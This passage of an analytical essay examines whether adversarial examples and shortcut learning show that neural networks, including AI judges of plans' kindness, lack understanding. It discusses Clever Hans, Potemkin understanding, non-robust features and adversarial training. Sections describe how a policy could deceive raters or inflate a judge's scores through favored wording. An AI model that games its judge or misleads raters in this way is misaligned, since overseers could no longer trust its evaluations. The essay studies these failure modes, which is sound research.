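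In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues studied a less absurd cue, using the pictures they had made to set shape against texture, such as the cat with an elephant's skin. Standard networks usually went by texture, while people went by shape. Unlike a source tag, wrinkled gray skin is a real property of elephants, and a zoologist might use it to identify one from a close photograph. The networks relied on it too much and in the wrong circumstances, which is a less serious failure than having learned nothing about elephants. In a 2020 review, Geirhos and a different group of co-authors described shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions.

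The best-known of these findings is weaker in newer, larger models. In 2023 Dehghani and colleagues at Google reported that an image network with 22 billion parameters went by shape in 87 percent of such conflicts, compared with about 96 percent for people. A finding about what classifiers use may therefore not hold for later models.

Shortcuts are sometimes easy to remove once noticed. Simplicia gives an example in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a later dialogue between her and Doomimir. Researchers trained a program to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the program still ran to the right-hand end. Placing the coin randomly in a couple of percent of the training games corrected this. Doomimir asks whether she could have predicted that failure. He expects that anyone who understood the inside of a language model would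 find thousands like it.

His question exposes a limit of the method, since experimenters can remove only the cues they think of. Von Osten, for example, wrongly believed that Hans could hear questions people spoke only in their heads, and his own trials with earmuffs seemed to confirm it. But Pfungst's first experiment did not depend on knowing the right cue. Nobody present knew the answer, so no movement, sound or smell from a person could convey it. A company could do something similar with its judge by having writers describe kind and cruel plans in the same format and with the same phrases, changing only what happens to the residents. That would remove warm wording, along with any stylistic cues nobody had thought of.

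### The Potemkin village

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy, makes the best-known claim that adversarial errors expose a lack of understanding. It describes classifiers that do very well on ordinary test images but fail on altered copies that people can't tell from the originals, such as a panda classified as a gibbon. Classifiers of different designs, trained on different parts of the data, often fail on the same altered image. The researchers write that these results suggest that such classifiers are "not learning the true underlying concepts that determine the correct output label," which is why they use the image of a Potemkin village.

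The shared failures are a good reason to look for a common cause, because independent accidents would rarely coincide. But the claim is about why classifiers succeed on natural images, and the evidence comes from images that rarely occur naturally. The researchers added a faint pattern to the panda image and left the animal's shape, fur and black eye patches intact, so the experiment doesn't show what produced the earlier right answer. The pattern might have overridden a process that recognizes pandas, or it might have worked because the classifier had been using similar faint patterns all along. In the second case, the Potemkin charge would be closer to the truth.

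Later research gave the second explanation some support. Simplicia mentions that adversarial examples often exploit features that do predict the label and that the network uses on ordinary images, though small pixel changes can reverse them. These non-robust features resemble the horse's cue in that they helped produce the earlier right answers. They differ from a source tag if they are real properties of pandas, though invisible ones.

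Goodfellow and his co-authors did not think the flaw was permanent. Later in the same paper they call criticism of deep networks for it "somewhat misguided", because such networks can represent functions that resist small alterations. Standard training doesn't require the networks to learn those functions.

### Tests made for people

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) uses the image of the Potemkin village again, in a different argument that requires no adversarial search. It argues that an exam with a few dozen questions can show that a student understands a subject, because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Nobody who holds one of the usual misconceptions can pass the exam. For example, someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so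 one or two questions will expose the mistake.

They state this formally. Let *X* be all the strings relevant to a concept, such as definitions and possible examples. An interpretation is a function *f* that marks each string in *X* as valid or invalid, and *f*\* is the correct one. *F*ₕ is the set of interpretations that people hold. A keystone is a smallest set of questions *S* such that

if *f* is in *F*ₕ and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*.

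A language model has potemkin understanding of a concept if it answers every question in the keystone set *S* correctly but its interpretation differs from the correct one, *f*\*, on other questions. A keystone test is sure to be valid for models if their possible interpretations are the same as people's. If models can misunderstand the concept in ways that people don't, they can pass the test without having the concept.

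This is sound as a warning about tests, and it applies to the company in the first example. If a new employee's ratings matched the staff's in a few hundred cases, that would be good evidence that the employee understands honesty, because people who misunderstand it do so in familiar ways. The same match is weaker evidence about a model whose possible failures nobody has identified.

As a definition of understanding, this is too strict because it requires total correctness. A model fails if *f* differs from *f*\* on even one string. By the same standard, a poet who miscounted syllables once would not understand haikus.

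The experiments are more informative than the definition because they measure how often models fail. Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models got 94.2 percent of the definitions right. Each model then had to use the concepts it had defined correctly by judging whether examples were instances of the concept, writing instances under constraints, and editing examples so that they did or did not qualify. The models failed 40 percent of the tasks in both writing and editing. In classification, they answered about 28 percent of the yes-or-no questions wrong, a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing.

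In one case GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme. Asked whether the word rhymed, the model correctly said no. The paper calls this combination irreconcilable with any answer a person would give. It is odd, but the model got both the explanation and the verdict right and failed only at the writing. An AI judge has to give verdicts, so this example is weaker evidence against a model's ability to judge than against its ability to write poetry.

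In a more direct test of verdicts, the researchers had models write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked the same model in a separate query which it was. The average score was 0.22, where 0 means perfect agreement and 1 means agreement no better than guessing. GPT-4o scored 0.64, but o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 0.03. In another procedure, a model wrote new questions, answered them and graded its answers. Its grades differed from the expected ones about 31 percent of the time. In the paper's example, one person's father and another person's mother had grandfathers who were brothers. Claude correctly answered that the two people were third cousins, then marked its own answer wrong. Many people who know what a cousin is would also lose count of the generations.

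*Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a blog post, makes the same complaint more generally. Students memorize definitions to pass exams and then cannot apply them, so a correct definition is a poor keystone even for people. The post also criticizes the paper for having no human comparison group and for doubling its error rates. The doubling does make the classification figure look worse than it is, but the paper scaled only the classification results in that table, so the post should not have halved the writing and editing figures too. Its writer concedes that the results are some evidence of poor generalization and guesses that people would do better.

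Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of the criticism. They simulated stricter keystones that required several correct classifications as well as a definition, and found that passing these improved later performance only modestly. They also give examples of mistakes that they think no one who understood the concept would make. But testing whether models misunderstand in ways that people don't requires human participants. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested both people and language models on a different task, short problems about cause and effect. When one word was changed so that the right answer changed, both made similar mistakes. The result doesn't cover rhyme schemes or Nash equilibria, but it makes it risky to assume that a strange-looking failure is unique to machines.

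The Potemkin experiments therefore give good reason to distrust a short exam as proof of understanding, at least for models of that generation, which are now well out of date. They do less to explain where the right answers came from. Pfungst could identify what Hans relied on when he answered correctly, but a gap between defining a concept and applying it doesn't show what produced the correct definitions.

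### Predicting the rater or judging the plan

When a system learns values, the most worrying cue may be the person who supplies the labels. In 2015 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, distinguished between learning to predict what label a person would give and learning to model the thing the person is labeling. Suppose *R*(*x*) is the rating that an actual rater would give a plan *x*, and *V*(*x*) is the verdict of a careful person who knows all the relevant facts. When raters are well informed and honest, *R* and *V* agree, so training on their ratings cannot favor one over the other. *R* and *V* differ wherever somebody can bribe or mislead the raters.

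In a new version of the care-home plan, the staff still hold back the letters, but the summary for raters mentions only "a quiet period of adjustment". The raters see nothing wrong and give the plan an 8. The judge has the full plan, including the page about the letters. It gives the plan a 2 if it has learned *V*, but an 8 if it has learned *R*, because that is the score the raters would give. A policy trained against a judge that has learned *R* is therefore rewarded for plans that deceive raters.

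Hans is a close parallel because he responded to what the questioner expected, which matched the truth as long as the questioner knew the answer. However, Hans did not understand the sum, while a system that predicts ratings may need a good grasp of both kindness and what raters overlook to predict them well. If so, its 8 for the doctored plan would show that its output follows the raters, but not that it fails to understand what they are rating. An investigator could test whether it understands by asking it to predict how the raters' verdict would change if they read the missing page.

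Developers can't solve this problem just by collecting labels for the hard cases. *What does it mean for correct operation to rely on transfer learning* quotes Christiano on a similar difficulty in mathematics, where people can train a system only on statements simple enough for them to check and must then hope that what it learned carries over to the rest. One reason for hope is that "answer as well as you can" seems a simpler rule to learn than "work out what a person would say". But a rule's simplicity in English is a poor guide to its simplicity for a network, especially a language model, which has already learned a lot about what people say.

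Simplicia offers a better reason. Networks have learned to read handwritten digits from data with twenty random labels for every correct one, so she asks why flawed human ratings should do more than slight damage. The result she cites holds as long as the correct label is at least a little more common than the most common wrong one. Ratings from careless raters usually meet that condition because they make different mistakes. But if raters have all read the same misleading summary, they make the same mistake and the wrong rating becomes the most common one, so her evidence offers little reassurance about deception.

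*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports an experiment on moral judgment with a method close to Pfungst's. The researchers first confirmed that language models' ratings of 30 moral scenarios closely matched people's. Then they reworded the scenarios slightly, which changed what happened in them. People's ratings changed, but the models' ratings hardly did, especially those of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini. In one pair of scenarios, someone sets traps to catch either cats or rats. People saw an ethical difference, while the models rated both as unethical. The researchers conclude that the models generalize from similar text instead of similar meaning.

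This is better evidence of a shortcut than any number of errors found by search, because the wording stayed nearly constant while the reasons changed, and the ratings followed the wording. It is not conclusive for every scenario, since a person who opposes killing rats would also rate both traps as wrong. The models were small or old even in 2025, so the experiment is more useful as a way to test a current judge than as a prediction of how that judge would do.

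### Which adversarial errors resemble the horse's

An adversarial error resembles Clever Hans's errors if the cue that caused it also produced the system's ordinary right answers. To test whether warm wording is such a cue, the company can write many kind plans and many cruel ones, each in both warm and flat prose, and compare the judge's average ratings. The numbers below are invented.

| What drives the ratings | Kind, warm | Kind, flat | Cruel, warm | Cruel, flat |
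|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 9 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Kindness | 9 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Both | 9 | 7 | 5 | 2 |

Natural plans nearly all fall into the first and last columns, because people tend to write warmly about kind plans and coldly about cruel ones. All three judges do well on those plans, so they don't show which judge the company has. Neither does the original 9 for the care-home plan, because a judge that rates by kindness might have made a mistake on that one plan. The second column is as important as the third because it shows whether kind plans lose their good ratings when the warm phrases are removed. If they do, the earlier ratings had the wrong cause.

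An error that depends on something absent from ordinary inputs doesn't by itself show that earlier right answers had the wrong cause. The meaningless string that raises any plan's score cannot have produced the judge's earlier successes, because none of the plans it rated then contained the string. The string might trigger a process in the network that also produces ordinary ratings, but then the evidence that those ratings had the wrong cause would have to come from studying that process. Likewise, the 56 scattered variants of the 300-word answer reveal a fault in the judge but don't offer another explanation of its successes, unless they turn out to share a cue with ordinary answers. Doomimir predicts such faults when he says that a network trained on a messy task will have "all sorts of weird squiggles" in the function it learns. These squiggles could be disastrous under heavy optimization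 even if the judge's ordinary ratings had the right cause.

Many real judges probably belong in the table's last row. Hans lost almost all his accuracy without the questioner, but a judge that scores kind plans two points lower when they are written in flat prose has been relying partly on wording and partly on something else. The company can measure how much each contributes, but it cannot conclude that the rest comes from a grasp of kindness until it has ruled out other cues that remain in flat prose, such as the mention of family visits.

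## What causes adversarial errors in neural networks?

Whether an error found by search casts doubt on a network's earlier correct answers depends on what happens inside the network when it errs. Researchers have studied this mostly in image classifiers, where such errors are easy to produce. To train a classifier, a computer calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the classifier's error. The same calculation, applied to an image's pixels, shows whether to raise or lower each pixel's value to increase the error. Researchers still disagree about why such tiny changes cause such large errors. Several of the main explanations may hold for the same network, but they have different implications for what the network has learned.

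### Many small effects that add up

Suppose a classifier tells pandas from gibbons by multiplying the brightness of each pixel by a weight and adding up the results. A positive total means panda and a negative total means gibbon. The picture has 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Someone changes each pixel's brightness by 0.01, which is too little to see. If she brightens the pixels with positive weights and darkens the rest, each change adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the total, and together they add 1. If she chooses each pixel's direction by coin toss, most of the changes cancel out, and the total typically moves by about √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01.

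Both altered pictures differ from the original by the same amount at every pixel, but the aimed change moves the total 100 times as far. If ordinary pictures score between −0.5 and 0.5, the aimed change can turn any gibbon into a panda, while the random one rarely changes the label. In general, if no pixel may change by more than ε, the total can move by as much as ε*mn*, where *n* is the number of pixels and *m* is the average size of a weight. An attacker can therefore move the total further in a picture with more pixels, without making the change to any single pixel more visible.

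*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, argues that deep networks make these errors because they are too linear, since engineers build them from nearly linear parts that are easier to train. Many researchers had previously blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity. To test their explanation, the researchers treated each network as linear around each image and changed every pixel by the same amount, in whichever direction raised the error. This crude method made one network misread 89.4 percent of a set of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent. The changes were visible, but people could still read the digits easily.

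Random changes to an input do much less harm than changes aimed at causing errors. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, a set of slides about the first research on adversarial examples, shows this with altered digits from that research. Aimed changes with an average size of 0.063, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced a network's accuracy to zero, while random noise with an average size of 0.1 left it at 51 percent.

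Something similar could happen to an AI judge that reads text. Suppose each of the 300 words in an answer can raise or lower the judge's rating by 0.02 points, depending on which synonym the writer picks. A writer who ignores the judge will typically move the rating by about a third of a point, but a policy that has learned to always pick the favored synonym will raise it by 6 points, without using any phrase that would look suspicious on its own.

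If this is the whole explanation, the error comes from a reasonable way of combining evidence. Adding up many weak signs works well when they vary more or less independently, but fails when someone pushes them all in the same direction. The same weights also produce the classifier's correct answers, so the error is relevant to how it reaches them. But the explanation holds whether the weights respond to something real about pandas or to an accident of the training pictures.

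A system could at least detect that an input is unfamiliar. Goodfellow and his co-authors also tested a network whose units respond only to inputs close to a stored example. It misclassified 55.4 percent of the adversarial digits, but its confidence in those wrong answers was low. The network generalized poorly, however, because it treated most new inputs as unfamiliar. The researchers tried to build deeper networks of this kind and found them hard to train.

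### Real patterns that people don't use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the weights often respond to something real. They define a feature as any function *f* that assigns a number to an image, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. In a task with two classes, the label *y* is either +1 or −1. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

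E[ *y* · *f*(*x*) ] ≥ ρ,

where E is the average over natural images and their labels. In other words, the feature tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if it remains useful after an adversary has made the worst permitted change δ to every image:

E[ min over permitted δ of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ) ] ≥ γ.

A useful but non-robust feature passes the first test but fails the second for every γ, including zero. For example, suppose the total computed by the panda classifier, suitably scaled, is a feature whose first average is 0.6. If aimed changes can always lower *y* · *f* by 1, the second average is −0.4. The feature helps classify natural images, but on altered ones it points, on average, to the wrong class.

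Ilyas and colleagues tested whether networks use such features by building a training set that looks mislabeled to people. They altered each image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to a new, randomly chosen class, then labeled it with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might be labeled "cat". They trained a fresh network on only these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labeled ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, it got 63.3 percent right, compared with 95.3 percent for a network trained normally and 10 percent for guessing. On a selection of larger photographs from ImageNet, it got 87.9 percent right, compared with 96.6 percent for a network trained normally.

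The alterations might have carried a little visible information about the new class. Gabriel Goh, another researcher, found that this could account for a small part of the accuracy. A stricter version of the experiment addresses this by giving every class a fixed wrong label, so all dogs, for example, become "cats". A network that relied on shape would learn to call dogs cats and then fail on ordinary pictures of dogs. The new network still got 43.7 percent right on CIFAR-10 and 64.4 percent on the ImageNet pictures. It must have learned from faint patterns that really are associated with cats, since the visible shapes in its training pictures would have led it to the wrong answers.

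In roughly the reverse experiment, the researchers rebuilt the training images to contain mainly the features used by a network already trained to resist adversarial changes. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with good accuracy and considerable resistance to such changes. When they used an ordinary network's features instead, the new network had good accuracy but almost no resistance. So a network's vulnerability depends partly on the patterns in its data, as well as on how it adds them up.

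This also explains why networks with different designs often fail on the same altered image, since they would tend to find the same useful patterns. In a comparison of five designs, those that learned more from the mislabeled pictures were fooled more often by adversarial examples made for the network that had produced those pictures.

The experiments don't show that every adversarial error has this cause. Ilyas and colleagues mention that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network could learn nothing about ordinary images. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, their reply to critics, they claim only that adversarial errors can arise from reversing useful features, and that standard attacks produce such errors.

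If the account is right, a network that calls the altered panda a gibbon has learned something true about gibbons that people don't use to recognize them. This would be more than memorizing the training pictures, since what the network learned works on new ones. Ilyas and colleagues point out that nothing makes a classifier favor a tail or ears over other features that predict the label equally well. Which features count as robust also depends on which changes to an image people decide to allow.

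This defense is much weaker for a judge of value. Someone who wants photographs sorted may not care which features the classifier uses, as long as they are reliable. But if people who write kind plans happened to use more commas, the number of commas would be a useful feature in the sense defined above. A judge that used it would have learned a true fact about writers but would still lack what Hills requires, because punctuation is never a reason to call a plan kind.

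### A boundary that is slightly wrong in many directions

Adversarial errors can also occur where there are no hidden patterns to learn. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks on an artificial task, deciding which of two spheres a point is on. The spheres have the same center, radii of 1 and 1.3, and exist in a space of 500 dimensions. A network can identify the correct sphere by measuring the point's distance from the center.

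One of their networks could express this rule exactly. After a suitable rotation of the axes, it takes a point with coordinates *z*₁ to *z*₅₀₀, calculates

α₁*z*₁² + α₂*z*₂² + … + α₅₀₀*z*₅₀₀²,

and assigns the point to the outer sphere if the result is greater than 1. Training sets the 500 values of α. The network is right about every point if each α is between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. If any α is outside that range, the network is wrong about some points.

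The researchers trained this network on a million points and then tested it on 10 million random points from each sphere. It made no errors, even though 325 of its 500 α values were outside the correct range (a caption in the same paper gives 394). For a point on the inner sphere, the squared coordinates add up to 1, so the network is effectively calculating a weighted average of its α values. A random point spreads the weight over all 500 values. If their average is around 0.8, the result will be close to 0.8 and the faults cancel out. But a point that lies entirely along an axis with an α of 1.2 gets a result of 1.2, and the network puts it on the wrong sphere. Such points almost never turn up by chance (the estimated error rate was about 1 in 10²⁰), but a search can find them directly.

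Training this network on 50 million points brought every α into the correct range and eliminated its errors. A more conventional network trained on the same number of points made no errors on 20 million random test points, but searches for errors still found some. On average, a random point on the inner sphere was 0.18 away from an error, while the two closest of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

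Gilmer and colleagues also prove that on this task, errors can't be both fairly common and far from most points. If a network correctly classifies a fraction *p* of the inner sphere in *n* dimensions, the average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√*n*, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1 percent, the limit is about 2.33/22.4, or 0.10. Doubling that distance would require an error rate below 2 in a million. This holds for any network, because in a high-dimensional space, almost every point is close to even a small region of errors.

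Real images are not spread out so evenly. For handwritten digits, a hypothetical set of errors can cover 1 percent of the images and still be an average of 6.59 away from an image. An ordinary trained network with an error rate of 0.7 percent had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. Geometry alone therefore doesn't make digit classifiers as fragile as they are.

The network trained on the spheres is almost perfectly accurate but has not learned the rule. Zack Davis remarks in his 2024 essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* that a person would not need a million points to notice that their distances from the center are all exactly 1 or 1.3. Still, the network calculates a distorted version of distance rather than relying on an unrelated cue, as Clever Hans did. An interpreter who follows Lewis in preferring natural properties would say that it measures distance badly, and would count the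 misclassified points as errors.

An AI judge might fail in the same way if it weighed hundreds of considerations and gave most of them slightly wrong weights. Ordinary plans involve many considerations, so the mistakes would cancel. A policy trained against the judge would learn to write plans that score extremely well on the few considerations the judge overrates. The judge might also ignore some considerations entirely. Gilmer and colleagues calculate that with 2,000 dimensions, a simplified network could ignore 62 percent of the coordinates and still err on only about one in 10¹⁴ points.

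### Artifacts

Buckner accepts that some of the patterns found by Ilyas and colleagues predict the labels of new images, but he argues that they need not reflect the objects in those images. He says that people discussing adversarial examples have assumed that a pattern is either noise, which is useless for prediction, or signal, which reflects the object itself. Engineers also recognize artifacts, which come from the way an instrument processes its input and can still be useful for prediction.

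A lens flare in a photograph is a familiar example. It shows where the light was and how strong, but nobody standing in the scene would have seen bright discs floating in the air. Buckner's more technical example is the Gibbs phenomenon. When engineers approximate a signal that jumps suddenly by adding up smooth waves, the sum overshoots next to the jump. The overshoot reliably marks where the jump is, but anyone who reads the signal's height from it will get the wrong value.

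Buckner thinks a network's processing could create similar artifacts, but he warns against dismissing a pattern just because people can't see it. Some birds have an extra type of color receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to us. The contrasts are real, and a scientist who ignored them might never understand the birds' courtship.

He suggests several ways to tell real features from artifacts. One is to find out which design choices produce which patterns, as engineers did when they traced checkerboard marks in computer-generated images to a particular setting. Another is to look for the same pattern with very different methods. The five designs that learned from the mislabeled pictures provide some evidence of this kind, but all five learned from labeled examples, so they could share an artifact of that kind of training. A pattern that belongs to cats should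 also be useful to a network that learns from data without labels, which is called self-supervised learning. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) extends the comparison to such networks.

Buckner also proposes testing whether changing the pattern gives control over the thing it indicates. On one of his cycling routes in Germany, sunlight flickering through the trees reliably gave him a migraine aura, a jagged shape that spreads across the field of vision. He had these auras nowhere else in Germany, so an aura was a perfect sign that he was in that forest. But treating the aura with medicine would not have changed the forest. Buckner adds that some sciences may have to settle for less control than this.

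The same test separates warm wording from kindness. A manager makes the residents better off by giving them their letters, but not by adding warm phrases to the care-home plan.

Buckner argues that whether something is an artifact also depends on what people want from it. J. J. Abrams deliberately filled a *Star Trek* film with lens flares, so in that film they were not artifacts. This makes it hard to permanently classify a pattern in an image network as an artifact or not. The purpose is clearer for a model that rates kindness, because its developer wants the ratings to depend on what a plan does to people.

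### Can more training remove the errors?

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes both sides of a 2018 disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano about whether such errors would last. Commenting on a summary of Christiano's research program, Yudkowsky said he expected networks trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting parameters in small steps, to contain "weird squiggles" that special inputs could exploit. He did not think developers could remove them with any realistic amount of extra computing power. He also did not expect anyone to have a competitive method without squiggles "findable by powerful intelligence" by the time people were trying to build human-level AI from such networks.

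Christiano answered that classifying every slightly altered image correctly probably takes a larger network, and therefore more data, than classifying most images correctly. He expected adversarial training to work with enough of both, and asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite. He saw a harder problem in errors so harmful that even a few would be unacceptable.

Adversarial training means training a network on the worst inputs that a search can find. Ordinary training adjusts the parameters θ to make the average loss *L*, a measure of error, as small as possible. Adversarial training instead minimizes

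E[ max over permitted δ of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ],

so that at each step one search looks for the most damaging change to each image, and another adjusts the network to withstand it.

In an early trial, Goodfellow and his co-authors reduced a network's error rate on adversarial digits from 89.4 to 17.9 percent by training it on adversarial examples. They had also enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer to reduce errors. Training on random noise instead hardly helped, with error rates of 86.2 and 90.4 percent in two versions. This fits the linear explanation, since random noise seldom pushes in the harmful direction. When the adversarially trained network was wrong, its average confidence was still 81.4 percent.

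*Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes later work by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, who used a stronger search that takes many small steps. They too found that robustness generally requires a larger network, as Christiano supposed. The search eventually fooled their digit classifier by erasing part of the loop of a 9 to make a 7 or a 4, or removing the left side of an 8 to make a 3, where before it had produced what looked like random specks. These changes alter what the digit looks like to a person, so the classifier is hardly wrong to change its answer. This is better evidence than a high score on natural images that a network recognizes the digits people see, though some meaningless specks remained and other kinds of attack still worked.

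Davis leaned cautiously toward Christiano's view. He was most impressed by later experiments in which changes to images designed to fool hardened classifiers also changed what people reported seeing. One commenter on his essay was less hopeful and thought adversarial training treats symptoms, because it teaches a network to give less weight to particular features but leaves it open to attacks nobody anticipated. Gilmer and colleagues give this worry some support by citing work that found errors in Madry's hardened networks just beyond the distance covered by the training.

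Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that, after a decade of work, image networks are still far less robust than human vision, at least to the changes that fool the networks. They asked how much of the space of possible images a network confidently assigns to one class. To sample these images, they started from random static and adjusted the pixels until the network classified the result as, for example, a cat with more than 90 percent confidence. They then estimated the number of independent directions in which the resulting images varied.

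A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so images can vary in at most 3,072 independent directions. The images that an ordinary network assigned to one class varied in about 3,060 of these directions, while real photographs of a class varied in about 10. The network classified 94.78 percent of natural images correctly, but no adversarial ones. Results were similarly extreme for CLIP, a network that matches images to descriptions. The images it matched to a string of gibberish were as varied as those it matched to "a photo of a bedroom". Because these sets extend into almost every part of the space of possible images, almost any image is close to one that the network misclassifies with high confidence.

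Across 18 networks, those that resisted attacks better had less varied sets of images that they classified as a given class. But even the most robust networks' sets included far more than photographs of the class. The images in these sets began to match what people see only for the few classes where the variety came close to that of real photographs.

The comparison with people is not entirely fair. The network's figure covers everything a search could make it accept, while the figure of 10 comes only from photographs, and people also recognize cats in cartoons, in mosaics and on badly tuned televisions. Each search also began with fresh static and stopped as soon as the network was confident, so the images kept much of the static's variety. The finding still counts against the networks, since no person would be 90 percent sure of seeing a cat in slightly adjusted static. But a correlation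 across 18 networks doesn't prove that the size of these sets causes the errors.

So far, these results favor Yudkowsky on how long the errors would last. They don't refute Christiano, who said that enough capacity and data would probably suffice but not how much. The evidence supports the direction of his claim, since adversarial training helps, larger networks benefit more from it, and the changes that still cause errors can become more like changes of meaning. The network's design may also matter, since training on 50 million points in the spheres experiment made one network perfect but left errors in another. Very large image networks go by shape in most ordinary conflicts between shape and texture, but this doesn't establish that they would be right about the worst image a search can find.

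The two men were also predicting different things. Christiano's forecast concerned small changes to natural images, while Yudkowsky had in mind any input that a powerful intelligence could find. An AI judge is closer to the second case, because the policy it judges can write any text, not just small edits of natural answers.

Adversarial training is harder to apply to plans than to images. Researchers usually assume that a small change to an image leaves its correct label the same, so a computer can label the altered images automatically. They can't assume this about plans, because changing one word can reverse the correct verdict. Christiano answered Yudkowsky by proposing to keep training on the strange inputs as the system produces them. For a judge of value, people would have to keep supplying the correct verdicts. The commenter who doubted adversarial training noted that this would be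 slow and expensive, and that if people's own judgments of value have adversarial examples, the judge would learn those errors from the labels.

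## Are people fooled in the same way?

The Müller-Lyer illusion consists of two lines of equal length. One has ordinary arrowheads at its ends, and the other has reversed arrowheads, whose fins spread away from the line. Most people see the second line as longer. A woman who measures both lines finds that they are equal, but the second still looks longer to her. If she then cuts two sticks to match the lines, she will still cut them to the same length.

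Inputs designed to mislead do mislead people, yet we still say that those people understand length, dogs or kindness. Such an error therefore cannot by itself rule out understanding, whether in a person or a machine. This argument from parity doesn't require people and machines to be equally easy to fool, because even one person who understands something and is still fooled about it by a designed input would show that understanding doesn't require robustness.

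The woman is a weak example once she has measured the lines, because she then correctly answers that neither is longer, whereas the AI judge's answer was the mistaken 9 it gave the care-home plan. She is a better example before she measures, when she wrongly says that the second line is longer. Even then she has the concept of length, since she knows what a ruler is for and changes her answer when she uses one.

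Some illusions may be a side effect of seeing well. A gray square looks darker on a white background than on a black one, even though it reflects the same light. Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2019), in *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained small networks to remove noise or blur from photographs and then showed them illusions of this kind. The simplest networks usually made errors in the same direction as people, even though nobody had trained them to imitate human vision. A much deeper network for removing noise had very weak illusions, mostly not in the human direction, so the task does not require human-like illusions. But the simpler networks show that a process learned for a useful task can also cause errors.

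People discovered or drew illusions one at a time, however, while a computer can find an adversarial example for almost any photograph. The comparison between people and machines therefore depends on what happens when someone runs a similar search against people.

### Fooling people in a hurry

Researchers can calculate how each pixel affects a network's answer, but nobody can do this for a brain. However, images that fool several networks often fool others too. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether such images would also fool people. They gave each of ten networks an extra first layer that blurred the image roughly as the eye does, and altered photographs so that the networks would confuse cats with dogs, spiders with snakes, or broccoli with cabbage. They changed pixels by up to 32 steps on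 a scale from 0 to 255. The changes were large enough to notice, but people with unlimited time generally still saw the original animal or vegetable.

Thirty-eight people looked at the pictures. Each picture appeared for only 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns, and the viewer pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". For comparison, the researchers turned the same pattern of changes upside down before adding it to the photograph. This kept the pattern equally strong but removed almost all its effect on networks. People made more mistakes with the upright pattern than with the upside-down one. The difference was clear for pets and vegetables but borderline for spiders and snakes.

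To test whether the pattern caused more mistakes only by making the picture harder to see, the researchers included trials in which both answers were wrong. For example, they altered a photograph of an airplane toward "dog" and asked whether it showed a cat or a dog. People chose the target animal more often than chance, so the pattern evidently carried some information about that animal that human vision could use.

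Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, object that people often read too much into this experiment. Viewers were right only about 75 percent of the time to begin with, in a task where guessing gives 50 percent. They also had to choose between similar things, and the pictures were large enough to extend well beyond the center of vision. This design was sensible for detecting a small effect, but the result doesn't show that anyone can make a person mistake one arbitrary object for another under good viewing conditions.

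The hurried viewer is a useful example for the argument from parity, though. She gives a wrong answer about a spider because of a pattern that a computer found by search, but she gets the same picture right when she has longer to look. She understood what a spider was throughout but lacked time, so her error is one of performance rather than competence.

### Faint effects without a time limit

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that the aimed patterns raised errors by about 4 to 9 percentage points in a hurried test of the same design. When people had unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, they still made errors 13.5 percent of the time with the aimed pattern, compared with 8.9 percent with the flipped one. However, the researchers thought the pattern might have covered parts of the picture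 that people needed to see.

They therefore designed experiments in which the viewer could not answer by recognizing the object. In one, 389 people saw pairs of altered copies of the same photograph and could look as long as they liked. The researchers might alter one copy toward "elephant" and the other toward "clock", although the photograph showed neither, and then ask which copy looked more like an elephant. The limit on how much any pixel could change varied by trial, from 2 to 16 steps out of 255. People chose the copy that the networks favored about 55 to 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. In two other experiments of this kind, the rates were 53 to 55 percent and 55 to 57 percent. People agreed with the networks more often when the changes were larger.

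Neither choice was a mistake, because neither copy showed an elephant. The experiments measured whether people are sensitive to the patterns at all, and they are slightly sensitive. This weakens the idea that adversarial patterns are always meaningless to people. But for a person, the visible shape of the object nearly always outweighs the faint pattern, whereas the pattern determines an ordinary network's answer.

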